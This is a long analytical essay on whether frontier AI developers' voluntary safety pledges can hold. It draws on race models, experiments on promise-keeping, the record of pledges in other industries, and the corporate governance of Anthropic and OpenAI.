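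Suppose *n* teams don't know how capable any team is, including their own. If a team makes a small cut to its safety level *s*, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if *μ*/(*en*) is above 1.

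With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. But if there are two teams and *e* is 0.5, meaning they mind losing half as much, both choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues do not calculate what happens if one team promises complete safety, but the answer follows from their assumptions. If the two teams start with a safety level of 0.5 each and only one moves to complete safety, the careful team wins just one race in eight. The chance of disaster depends on the winner's safety level, so it falls only from 50% to 44%. This is the race argument against acting alone, which Anthropic used in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of its rivals.

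If the rival instead believes the promise and responds to it, it no longer has to cut safety as much to win. Its best choice of safety level rises to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. Even the team that made the promise does better, with an expected score of 0.33 instead of 0.25. But that team could then raise its score to about 0.43 by secretly cutting its own safety, so the rival has good reason to doubt the promise unless the first team has made itself unable to break it.

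Gan quantifies a race in which companies choose their speed. In his scenario, three companies each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

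The gap is large because each company bears only part of the danger it adds and wants to win the market. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) by at least 0.0025. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from its hope of winning the market. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only partway to that pace. A pledge by all three to slow down would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

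Gan says that these inputs are illustrative, not estimates. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition to make the model reproduce a race at that speed. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence, but the reason a pledge on speed fails does not depend on them. Audits of the kind in the White House accord could still help. When Gan makes every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies respond by racing faster, which cancels some of the benefit.

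Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic. They model two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time and can see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *v*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which racing brings on disaster:

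- Below (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and lasting restraint by both is not an equilibrium.
- Between that level and (1 − *v*)*α*, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and each outcome sustains itself.
- Above (1 − *v*)*α*, keeping pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The two limits differ because firms avoid the damage from each other's progress only when they slow down together. In one of the paper's examples from the middle range, a firm with a small lead slows down for a while, but its rival never does. The firm ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but a firm that cares only about profit would still not slow down.

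*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that rivals will race however large the catastrophe might be. In its model, a disaster hurts the runner-up as much as the winner, so only the fear of coming second affects a company's decision about whether to go first. The conclusions differ largely because the models make different assumptions about how much a company loses by coming second. A shared danger gives a company reason to wait if the runner-up can still earn good profits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but much less reason if second place is worth almost nothing, because the company then has little to protect.

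Other papers dispute the assumption that racing is always advantageous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that people may overestimate what the winner gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds conditions under which halting work on superintelligence is in a country's own interest.

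People may not weigh the danger as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but its risk built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The study found no support for its prediction that the level of risk would affect participants' choices. Unsafe choices were driven by how participants had started, what their opponents did and the fear of falling behind. The risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment did not directly test how people respond to the risk of a shared catastrophe. Still, the results suggest that warnings about danger may do little to slow a company that thinks it is losing.

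### Promises that depend on rivals

If a company would lose too much by holding back alone, it can promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, such a promise can be self-enforcing. Each firm keeps its development in step with safety research, and if either breaks away, both race permanently. A firm that cheats gets a head start but loses the safer outcome that both firms prefer.

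In the middle range, restraint survives only if the firms can detect a breach soon enough. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so one that breaks its promise may build up a lead before the others notice. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information makes a race more dangerous. In their example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once the teams know each other's capabilities. But their teams choose a level of safety once and cannot react to each other. Companies that have made conditional promises need to react, so openness is probably worth the risk for them.

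*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the same problem in a pause between the United States and China. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up with the frozen frontier faster. The other side then has less time to respond, even though the gap in capability is no wider.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a way to settle whether a condition has been met. Every developer would sign a separate agreement with the same outside auditor, who would test all their models for dangerous abilities. Each would promise to pause certain work if its own model or another developer's failed. The companies would no longer have to take one another's word for the results. Antitrust law is again an obstacle, because a court might see the scheme as an agreement to restrict output. A pause required by law would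 not have this problem. A company that promised only to stop competing, as OpenAI's Charter does in part, might also avoid it because the company would be acting alone.

A more basic objection is that even two sincere companies can race forever without breaking their word, if each has promised to slow down once the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, racing remains an equilibrium throughout the middle range even though both firms would prefer restraint. The problem is worse with five developers, because if each insists that all the others join, a single refusal releases everyone.

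The wording of the condition therefore matters as much as the promised action. A promise to slow down from a fixed date if two named rivals do the same could plausibly take effect, while a promise to slow down only if every developer in the world does commits a company to very little. One company could also go first with a small step that it can reverse if nobody follows. This risks little and shows the others that their own condition can be met.

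### Promises in the laboratory

The theory so far assumes that companies care only about what they gain or lose, but people in experiments keep many promises that they could profit from breaking, even with no reputation at stake. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired strangers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to play a game once. The first player could stay out, which gave both players $5, or trust the second. A trusted second player could either take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 with a probability of five in six and nothing otherwise. A first player who received nothing could not tell whether the second had taken the $14 or had rolled and been unlucky.

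When the players could not communicate, 20 of 45 second players (44%) chose to roll. When the second player could first send a written message, 28 of 42 (67%) chose to roll. Messages from the first player made no such difference. Across two versions of the game, 38 of the 48 people who promised to roll did so, compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise.

That last comparison exaggerates the effect of promising, since people who already meant to roll may have been more willing to say so. The rise from 44% to 67% is better evidence, because it compares the whole group that could send messages with the whole group that could not. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports nearly the same results with a double-blind procedure, so people do not seem to have kept their word only because the experimenters might be watching.

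Charness and Dufwenberg thought that people keep promises to avoid the guilt of disappointing someone who expects them to. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) tested this with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs exchanged messages, and most people promised to roll if they got to decide. The computer then picked one player in each pair to decide, and gave half of these deciders a new partner. The switched deciders could read what their new partner had been told earlier, but the new partners did not know about the switch and so had no reason to expect less.

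Deciders who still had their original partner kept their promise 73% of the time. When deciders who had made a promise were switched to a partner who had received one from somebody else, only 54% rolled, almost the same as the 52% who rolled when the new partner had received no promise. Yet deciders thought that partners who had received a promise had similar expectations, whether it came from them or from somebody else. People seem to feel bound by promises they made themselves but hardly at all by a stranger's.

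This is a serious problem for applying the results to companies, because their managers and owners change. A chief executive who inherits a safety promise is in much the same position as Vanberg's deciders with new partners. The people the promise was meant for may still rely on it, but the new chief executive never made it. A new owner may feel even less bound, having bought the company without taking on the previous owner's sense of obligation. Even the person who made the promise may feel less obligation to "humanity" than to someone they have just exchanged messages with.

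The form of a promise also affects how well it works. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free-form messages with a single standard promise that the second player could choose to send, and it was much less effective than the messages. A pledge that a government drafts and several companies sign is closer to the standard promise than to a message in someone's own words.

Companies also make decisions in groups. Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, ran the 2006 game with individuals and with two-person teams that discussed their choices by text. Individuals and teams made clear promises about equally often, in 57% and 56% of cases. Individuals kept 60% of their promises and teams only 27%, not much more than the 21% of teams that cooperated when no messages were possible. Discussion apparently helped the teams justify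 the selfish choice. When one member decided for both without discussion, the teams cooperated more than individuals did.

A two-person team of students is very different from a company with a board, lawyers and thousands of employees. Participants in the laboratory stood to gain $4 by breaking a promise, and they could not lose a customer or a job over it. None of these experiments allowed for the possibility that a company's employees may hold its managers to a promise the managers would rather forget. But if the managers no longer feel bound by a promise, whether the company keeps it will depend on those employees, on the company's reputation, or on somebody outside with the power to enforce it.

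## What happened to voluntary pledges in other industries

Most AI pledges are too recent to judge by their results, but researchers have had years to check the promises companies made in older industries. The effect of these promises is hard to measure, mainly because companies choose whether to sign. Signatories that later behave better than other firms may already have been better before they signed, and those that behave worse may have signed to deflect criticism. The more careful studies try to correct for this, often by pairing each signatory with a similar firm that did not sign and comparing how the two changed.

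### The Business Roundtable's promise to all stakeholders

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a Business Roundtable statement that companies should deliver value to all their stakeholders. The association had said since 1997 that corporations exist mainly to serve shareholders, and many newspapers treated the change as historic. The economist Luigi Zingales called the statement "a marketing ploy with no real bite" (Fortune, 2021).

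Bebchuk and Tallarita asked companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's stakeholder statement who had approved the decision. A company that intended to change its purpose would normally ask its board, but only one of the 48 companies that replied said its board had approved signing (*‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show*, 2020). The two Harvard legal scholars then examined the documents of more than 130 signatories over the next two years. Most still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first, and those that revised their guidelines generally did nothing to improve the position of other stakeholders (*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, 2022). Board Agenda's *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement mostly for show says study* (2021) reports that the two scholars believe the statement helped to head off government intervention.

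A company can treat its workers better without amending its guidelines, so Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the conduct of signatories and their peers. They found no evidence that signatories had favoured stakeholders before or after signing, and signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than their peers. Size may explain part of the difference, because the Roundtable's members include many of America's largest companies, and inspectors have more to find at a company with more sites. Rajgopal's main complaint is that nobody can hold the signatories to account, and in an article from Columbia Business School he asks why anyone would bother with such a pledge.

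*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) provides the best evidence in the signatories' favour. It found that they were slightly more likely than other public companies to stop doing business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had higher environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings when they signed, and signing was associated with higher ratings later. ESG ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose about themselves, which may be why signatories look better on them than on counts of violations. Even if the ratings are accurate, the 2019 statement can't have caused the lead that signatories already had when they signed it. The paper offers much stronger evidence that signing indicated how a company behaved than that it changed the company's behaviour.

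### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members must adopt.

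The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme originally contained more than 100 management practices but no required results. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. Members assessed their own progress each year, and by 2000 the trade association had not expelled any of them for falling short. One of its directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1992 campaigners phoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% of the plants responded, and only 17% of those answered every question.

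American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could test whether the programme worked. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

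The gap between members and non-members of Responsible Care was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care failed to help than that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and progress sped up after 1989, but mostly among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to non-members and so increased the pressure on them to improve.

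Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account more directly for firms' reasons for joining. An earlier draft of their paper illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership costs the company less, so it becomes more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana then joins too, even though nothing in Louisiana has changed. Plants that belong because of pressure on another of the company's plants can be compared more fairly with plants outside the programme. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another.

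Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% in a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of decline. King and Lenox had already proposed that membership makes careful and careless firms look alike and so protects the careless ones from outside pressure, which could explain the result.

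*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found the opposite effect on accidents. It estimates that membership in the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. Even on that estimate, the programme saved $180 million a year.

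Firms' own interests probably explain much of the difference. An explosion destroys the owner's equipment and injures its workers, whereas lawful emissions mostly harm the neighbours. After Bhopal, every firm also knew that one disaster could harm the whole industry. A programme that shares good safety practices can therefore reduce accidents without penalties, because its members already want to prevent them.

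In 2002 Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council told critics in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* that the council had replaced its old codes with a modern management system. From 2005 the council also required every member to be certified by an independent third party. Many critics had wanted this remedy, but it seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

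Other firms may have caught up with the programme's members by then, leaving little for certification to improve. But the certifiers also checked management practices, and a firm can have excellent procedures and still pollute heavily. An AI developer could similarly pass an audit of its safety procedures and then release a dangerous model.

### Corporate climate targets

Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, published in Nature Climate Change, looked for the outcomes of targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. Of these companies, 633 had met their targets, 88 had failed, and 320 (31%) had published no outcome that the researchers could find. Outcomes should be easy to check, because climate targets usually specify an amount and a year. The airline Finnair was one company whose target disappeared, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies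 are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By 2020 Finnair had replaced its original target with promises to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, only 16 explicitly said so, and the press reported on just three of the failures. Lu and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings. New targets, by contrast, attracted wide coverage, and rating agencies viewed them favourably. A company can therefore gain more from announcing a target than it loses by missing it, which makes it hard to rely on promises enforced only by reputation.

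Companies may have promised cuts they already expected to make, so the 633 successes don't prove that the targets worked. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a nonprofit, now certifies many firms' targets as ambitious enough to fit the Paris climate agreement. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) cites earlier research showing that companies had met many of these targets within the same year that SBTi approved them.

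Several studies find real cuts, especially in emissions that companies control directly. Schüder and colleagues compared matched firms in a sample of 3,113 for up to four years after participants joined SBTi. Participants reduced direct emissions from their own operations but not those from suppliers and customers. They also reported lower emissions from electricity, but only on a measure that gives companies credit for buying renewable power. The improvement disappeared when the researchers used the actual mix of power on local grids. Contracts for renewable power may still help finance new wind and solar farms, but part of the reported progress clearly comes from accounting.

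The cuts also take time. *The role of science-based targets on carbon mitigation* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) found that emissions began to fall significantly only several years after companies adopted a target. In Sun and colleagues' sample of more than 700 firms, a small group of early adopters improved after four or five years, but adopters as a whole showed no consistent effect. Most firms in the sample had adopted their targets in 2020 or 2021, so the study may have ended too early to detect one.

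Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, examined longer-term promises. In their sample of 1,972 large companies, the number with a net zero target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. They compared adopters with similar firms before and after adoption, using emissions data for about 1,600 companies. Emissions generally fell slightly after adoption, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some of the more demanding management practices improved, often starting shortly before the company announced its target, so the announcement may have been one step in a change already under way.

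*Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) compared companies' emissions in the four years before and after they voluntarily committed to cut them, and found a significant fall. But companies with low emissions were the most likely to commit, and the heaviest polluters mostly stayed out or made weaker promises. The published version (2025) concludes that the effect on companies' total emissions has been small.

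Investors seem able to tell some serious promises from empty ones. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, studied 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall in response. The firms with the largest falls went on to cut their emissions the most. Investors apparently expected those firms to spend money on meeting their targets, so the announcement worked as a costly signal.

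AI is now putting pressure on companies' climate pledges. In *Emission Impossible*, Tonello (2026) reports that 58% of the S&P 500 companies with a target for direct emissions had flat or rising direct emissions between 2021 and 2025. AI data centres have increased demand for power and compete with climate projects for capital. In 2025, Google's electricity demand rose by 37% and Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34%. Google had promised to reach net zero by 2030 and Amazon by 2040. Neither deadline has passed, but both companies expanded their data centres despite the growing strain on their pledges.

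### Nuclear operators and Bangladeshi factories

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 convinced American nuclear operators that an accident at one plant could close every plant. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspection teams include engineers from other operators. INPO grades each plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is badly run faces embarrassment in front of the peers most able to judge it.

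INPO cannot close a plant, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. By 2000 INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the 1990s. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

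His evidence is a detailed case study, without the comparison groups available for Responsible Care. Nearly all the operators joined INPO at once, and the government tightened its own rules after the same accident, so it is hard to separate INPO's effect from that of the stricter rules. Responsible Care is easier to evaluate partly because so many chemical firms did not join.

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing brands had been sending their own auditors to Bangladeshi factories for years. Within weeks of the collapse, many of these brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with international trade unions, and more than 200 companies eventually joined. Signing was voluntary, but the accord was a binding contract for the companies that signed.

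The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety paid independent engineers to inspect some 1,600 factories and published their reports. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and stop buying from any factory that refused to carry them out. If a brand broke these commitments, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the award. The unions brought two cases in 2016 and settled both, one for $2.3 million. By the time the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards that inspectors first found, according to the accord's own figures.

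Some of the factory repairs made under the Bangladesh accord might have happened anyway, because the Rana Plaza collapse also led the Bangladeshi government and a rival group of mainly American brands to start inspections. But the accord's inspectors recorded specific defects and went back to check whether the factories had fixed them. Their records are much better evidence than a company's description of its own efforts.

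### Which promises held, and how far AI resembles them

| Pledge | Who checked | Cost of breaking it | Would one firm's failure hurt the others? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Roundtable statement | Nobody | Almost none | Hardly | No clear change in conduct |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Members, with some peer review from 1996 | Possible expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Yes, after a major accident | Fewer accidents but more pollution |
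| Responsible Care from 2005 | Independent certifiers of management practices | Possible loss of membership | Yes, after a major accident | No measurable further gain |
| Climate targets | SBTi approves some targets; few outsiders follow up the results | Almost none | Hardly | Small, slow cuts |
| INPO | Engineers, including some from other operators | Embarrassment, or a report to a regulator that could close the plant | Yes, severely | Safer plants, according to Rees |
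| Bangladesh accord | Independent engineers | Lost orders for factories, arbitration for brands | Partly | Most known hazards fixed |

King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, together with impartial checks on compliance. INPO and the accord fit this description, but the evidence for both comes from case studies, so it is weaker than the statistical evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution. The results of certification also suggest that inspection does little when it covers only procedures and has no serious consequences.

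When an accident at one company can hurt the others, they have a reason to watch one another, but they can also protect themselves by managing public opinion. King and Lenox make this point about the chemical industry, which created the Responsible Care program because its reputation was in danger. A trade association can repair an industry's reputation without reducing its pollution. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them.

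Like nuclear power, frontier AI has only a few companies and could cause a catastrophe. The main difference is that government regulation shielded nuclear operators from much of the competition, so they could share safety lessons or close a plant for repairs without losing customers to a rival. An AI developer that delays a model may lose sales within weeks. Nuclear operators also answered to a regulator that could shut them down, whereas Amodei and Hassabis are still asking for an American body that could keep an unsafe model off the market.

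Chemical companies compete with one another, as AI developers do, and Responsible Care let them set their own goals, much as AI developers write their own safety frameworks. That precedent supports economic theory's prediction that AI pledges will work best where the developer's interests match the public's. A catastrophe would hurt the developer too, but chemical accidents happened often enough for firms to learn from them, and AI developers can't rely on repeated catastrophes to learn how to prevent them.

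Outsiders also know less about AI companies than about chemical companies. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report their emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. No comparable public register exists for AI developers.

The Bangladesh accord shows that companies can make a voluntary promise enforceable before any government acts. AI developers could sign a similar contract with an outside body, but they would have to accept limits on their own products, whereas the clothing brands mainly agreed to police their suppliers. The accord's engineers could also tell whether a building was safe, for example by calculating the load on a column or checking that a fire door opened. AI researchers do not yet have an equally reliable test of whether a model is safe to release.

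## What the companies' legal structures require of them

OpenAI and Anthropic have written their missions into their corporate charters and given bodies meant to protect those missions the power to choose directors. The clothing brands that signed the Bangladesh accord, by contrast, gave trade unions a contract to enforce. How much the AI companies' arrangements constrain them depends on what a court would require directors to do and who can replace directors who neglect the mission.

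### Public benefit corporations

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the prevailing norm is that directors should maximise shareholders' returns. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that this norm favours profit when safety and profit conflict. Directors still have a good deal of discretion, because under the business judgment rule a court won't second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome.

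Directors have much less discretion when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was far more than their advisers said the company was worth.

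The directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern, because they must balance stockholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. But Delaware's statute doesn't rank the three or assign them weights. Directors meet their duty under it if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest.

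Suppose a board spends an afternoon considering its safety team's objections and its sales forecasts, then releases a model on schedule. To win in court, a plaintiff would have to show that the directors did not understand what they were deciding, that one of them had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have released the model. The last would be extremely hard to prove because experts disagree about how dangerous current models are. The same rule would protect the board if it had delayed the model for a year.

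Only stockholders can sue over the balance. The directors owe members of the public no duty on account of the public benefit, so a person injured by a model might sue over the injury but not over the neglect of the mission. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made a suit much easier to bring. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, about 22,500 shares would be enough. OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders would need the full 2%, which is worth $25 billion at investors' valuation of $1.25 trillion.

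A stockholder with standing may also oppose what the mission requires, and could argue that the board gave up too much profit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a benefit corporation can treat the public as "a mere pretext" and that the legal form will do little to stop it. Courts have had few chances to test this conclusion because few PBCs are publicly listed. The best known are the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva, all far smaller than Anthropic.

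### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Because the statute leaves so much to the directors, the power to choose them is very important. Anthropic has divided that power among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
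| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust gained its power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust reached a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A month later another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. The trust had still not replaced him in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*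 (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer loops on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, with Amodei, as chief executive, entitled to break a tie. The trust controlled four of the seven seats, but it went more than four months without a majority of the votes because it had left one of those seats empty.

The general vote elects the other three directors. Before the listing, common stockholders chose two of them and investors with preferred stock chose one. Now the founders can outvote everyone else for all three through their Class F share, so outside investors have lost the one seat they controlled. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic kept this arrangement in its final prospectus in November, and that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google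 13.4%, but neither has a general vote. Both have contracts with Anthropic that give them rights their shares don't.

The founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, by Lichtenberg's figures, and have pledged to give away 80% of that. The Class F share lets them do so without losing control, because its 50.1% doesn't depend on how much stock they own or how much the company issues. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes split the same way as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

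KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes the board harder to take over quickly. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust will matter more when the founders have gone. Anthropic has also provided for the share passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

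The trustees choose their own successors, by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. Four of the five places are filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

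Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The company's founders helped pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise, and Anthropic must notify them before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Otherwise they have to work through the directors they elect.

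A super-majority of stockholders can also terminate the trust and remove the directors it appointed, a provision Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The details were secret for years, which prompted the complaint in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust's rules were still undisclosed four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article. The loops post found no kill switch in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

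The share sale probably changed who can use the super-majority to overrule the trust. If the super-majority is a share of the general vote, outside investors can't reach it without the founders, because everyone else together has only 49.9%. This fits Mowshowitz's reading that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust would then depend on the continued consent of the people it is supposed to check. The founders' need for employee support may be the trust's best protection, if Amodei is right about why so many employees joined the company.

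### OpenAI before and after October 2025

OpenAI's founders hoped to fund research with donations, but these fell far short. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. The nonprofit would keep everything above the cap. Its directors chose their own successors and had the final say over the subsidiary through a chain of companies. An investor who expected AI to be worth trillions would therefore gain nothing from profits above the cap, and had no vote to push for them.

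In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a PBC. Under this proposal, the nonprofit would mainly have given away money and had little real control of the business, according to Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control, citing its talks with the two offices and advice from civic leaders. This is good evidence that OpenAI was constrained, because it had published a different plan only five months earlier.

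The restructuring of October 2025 abolished the cap on returns. In exchange for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a campaign against the conversion. These matter most for decisions about models:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps its power to choose the PBC's directors for as long as it holds a special class of stock, under the memorandum from the California Attorney General (2025).
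- On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people with no vote on the PBC's board.
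- The PBC must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

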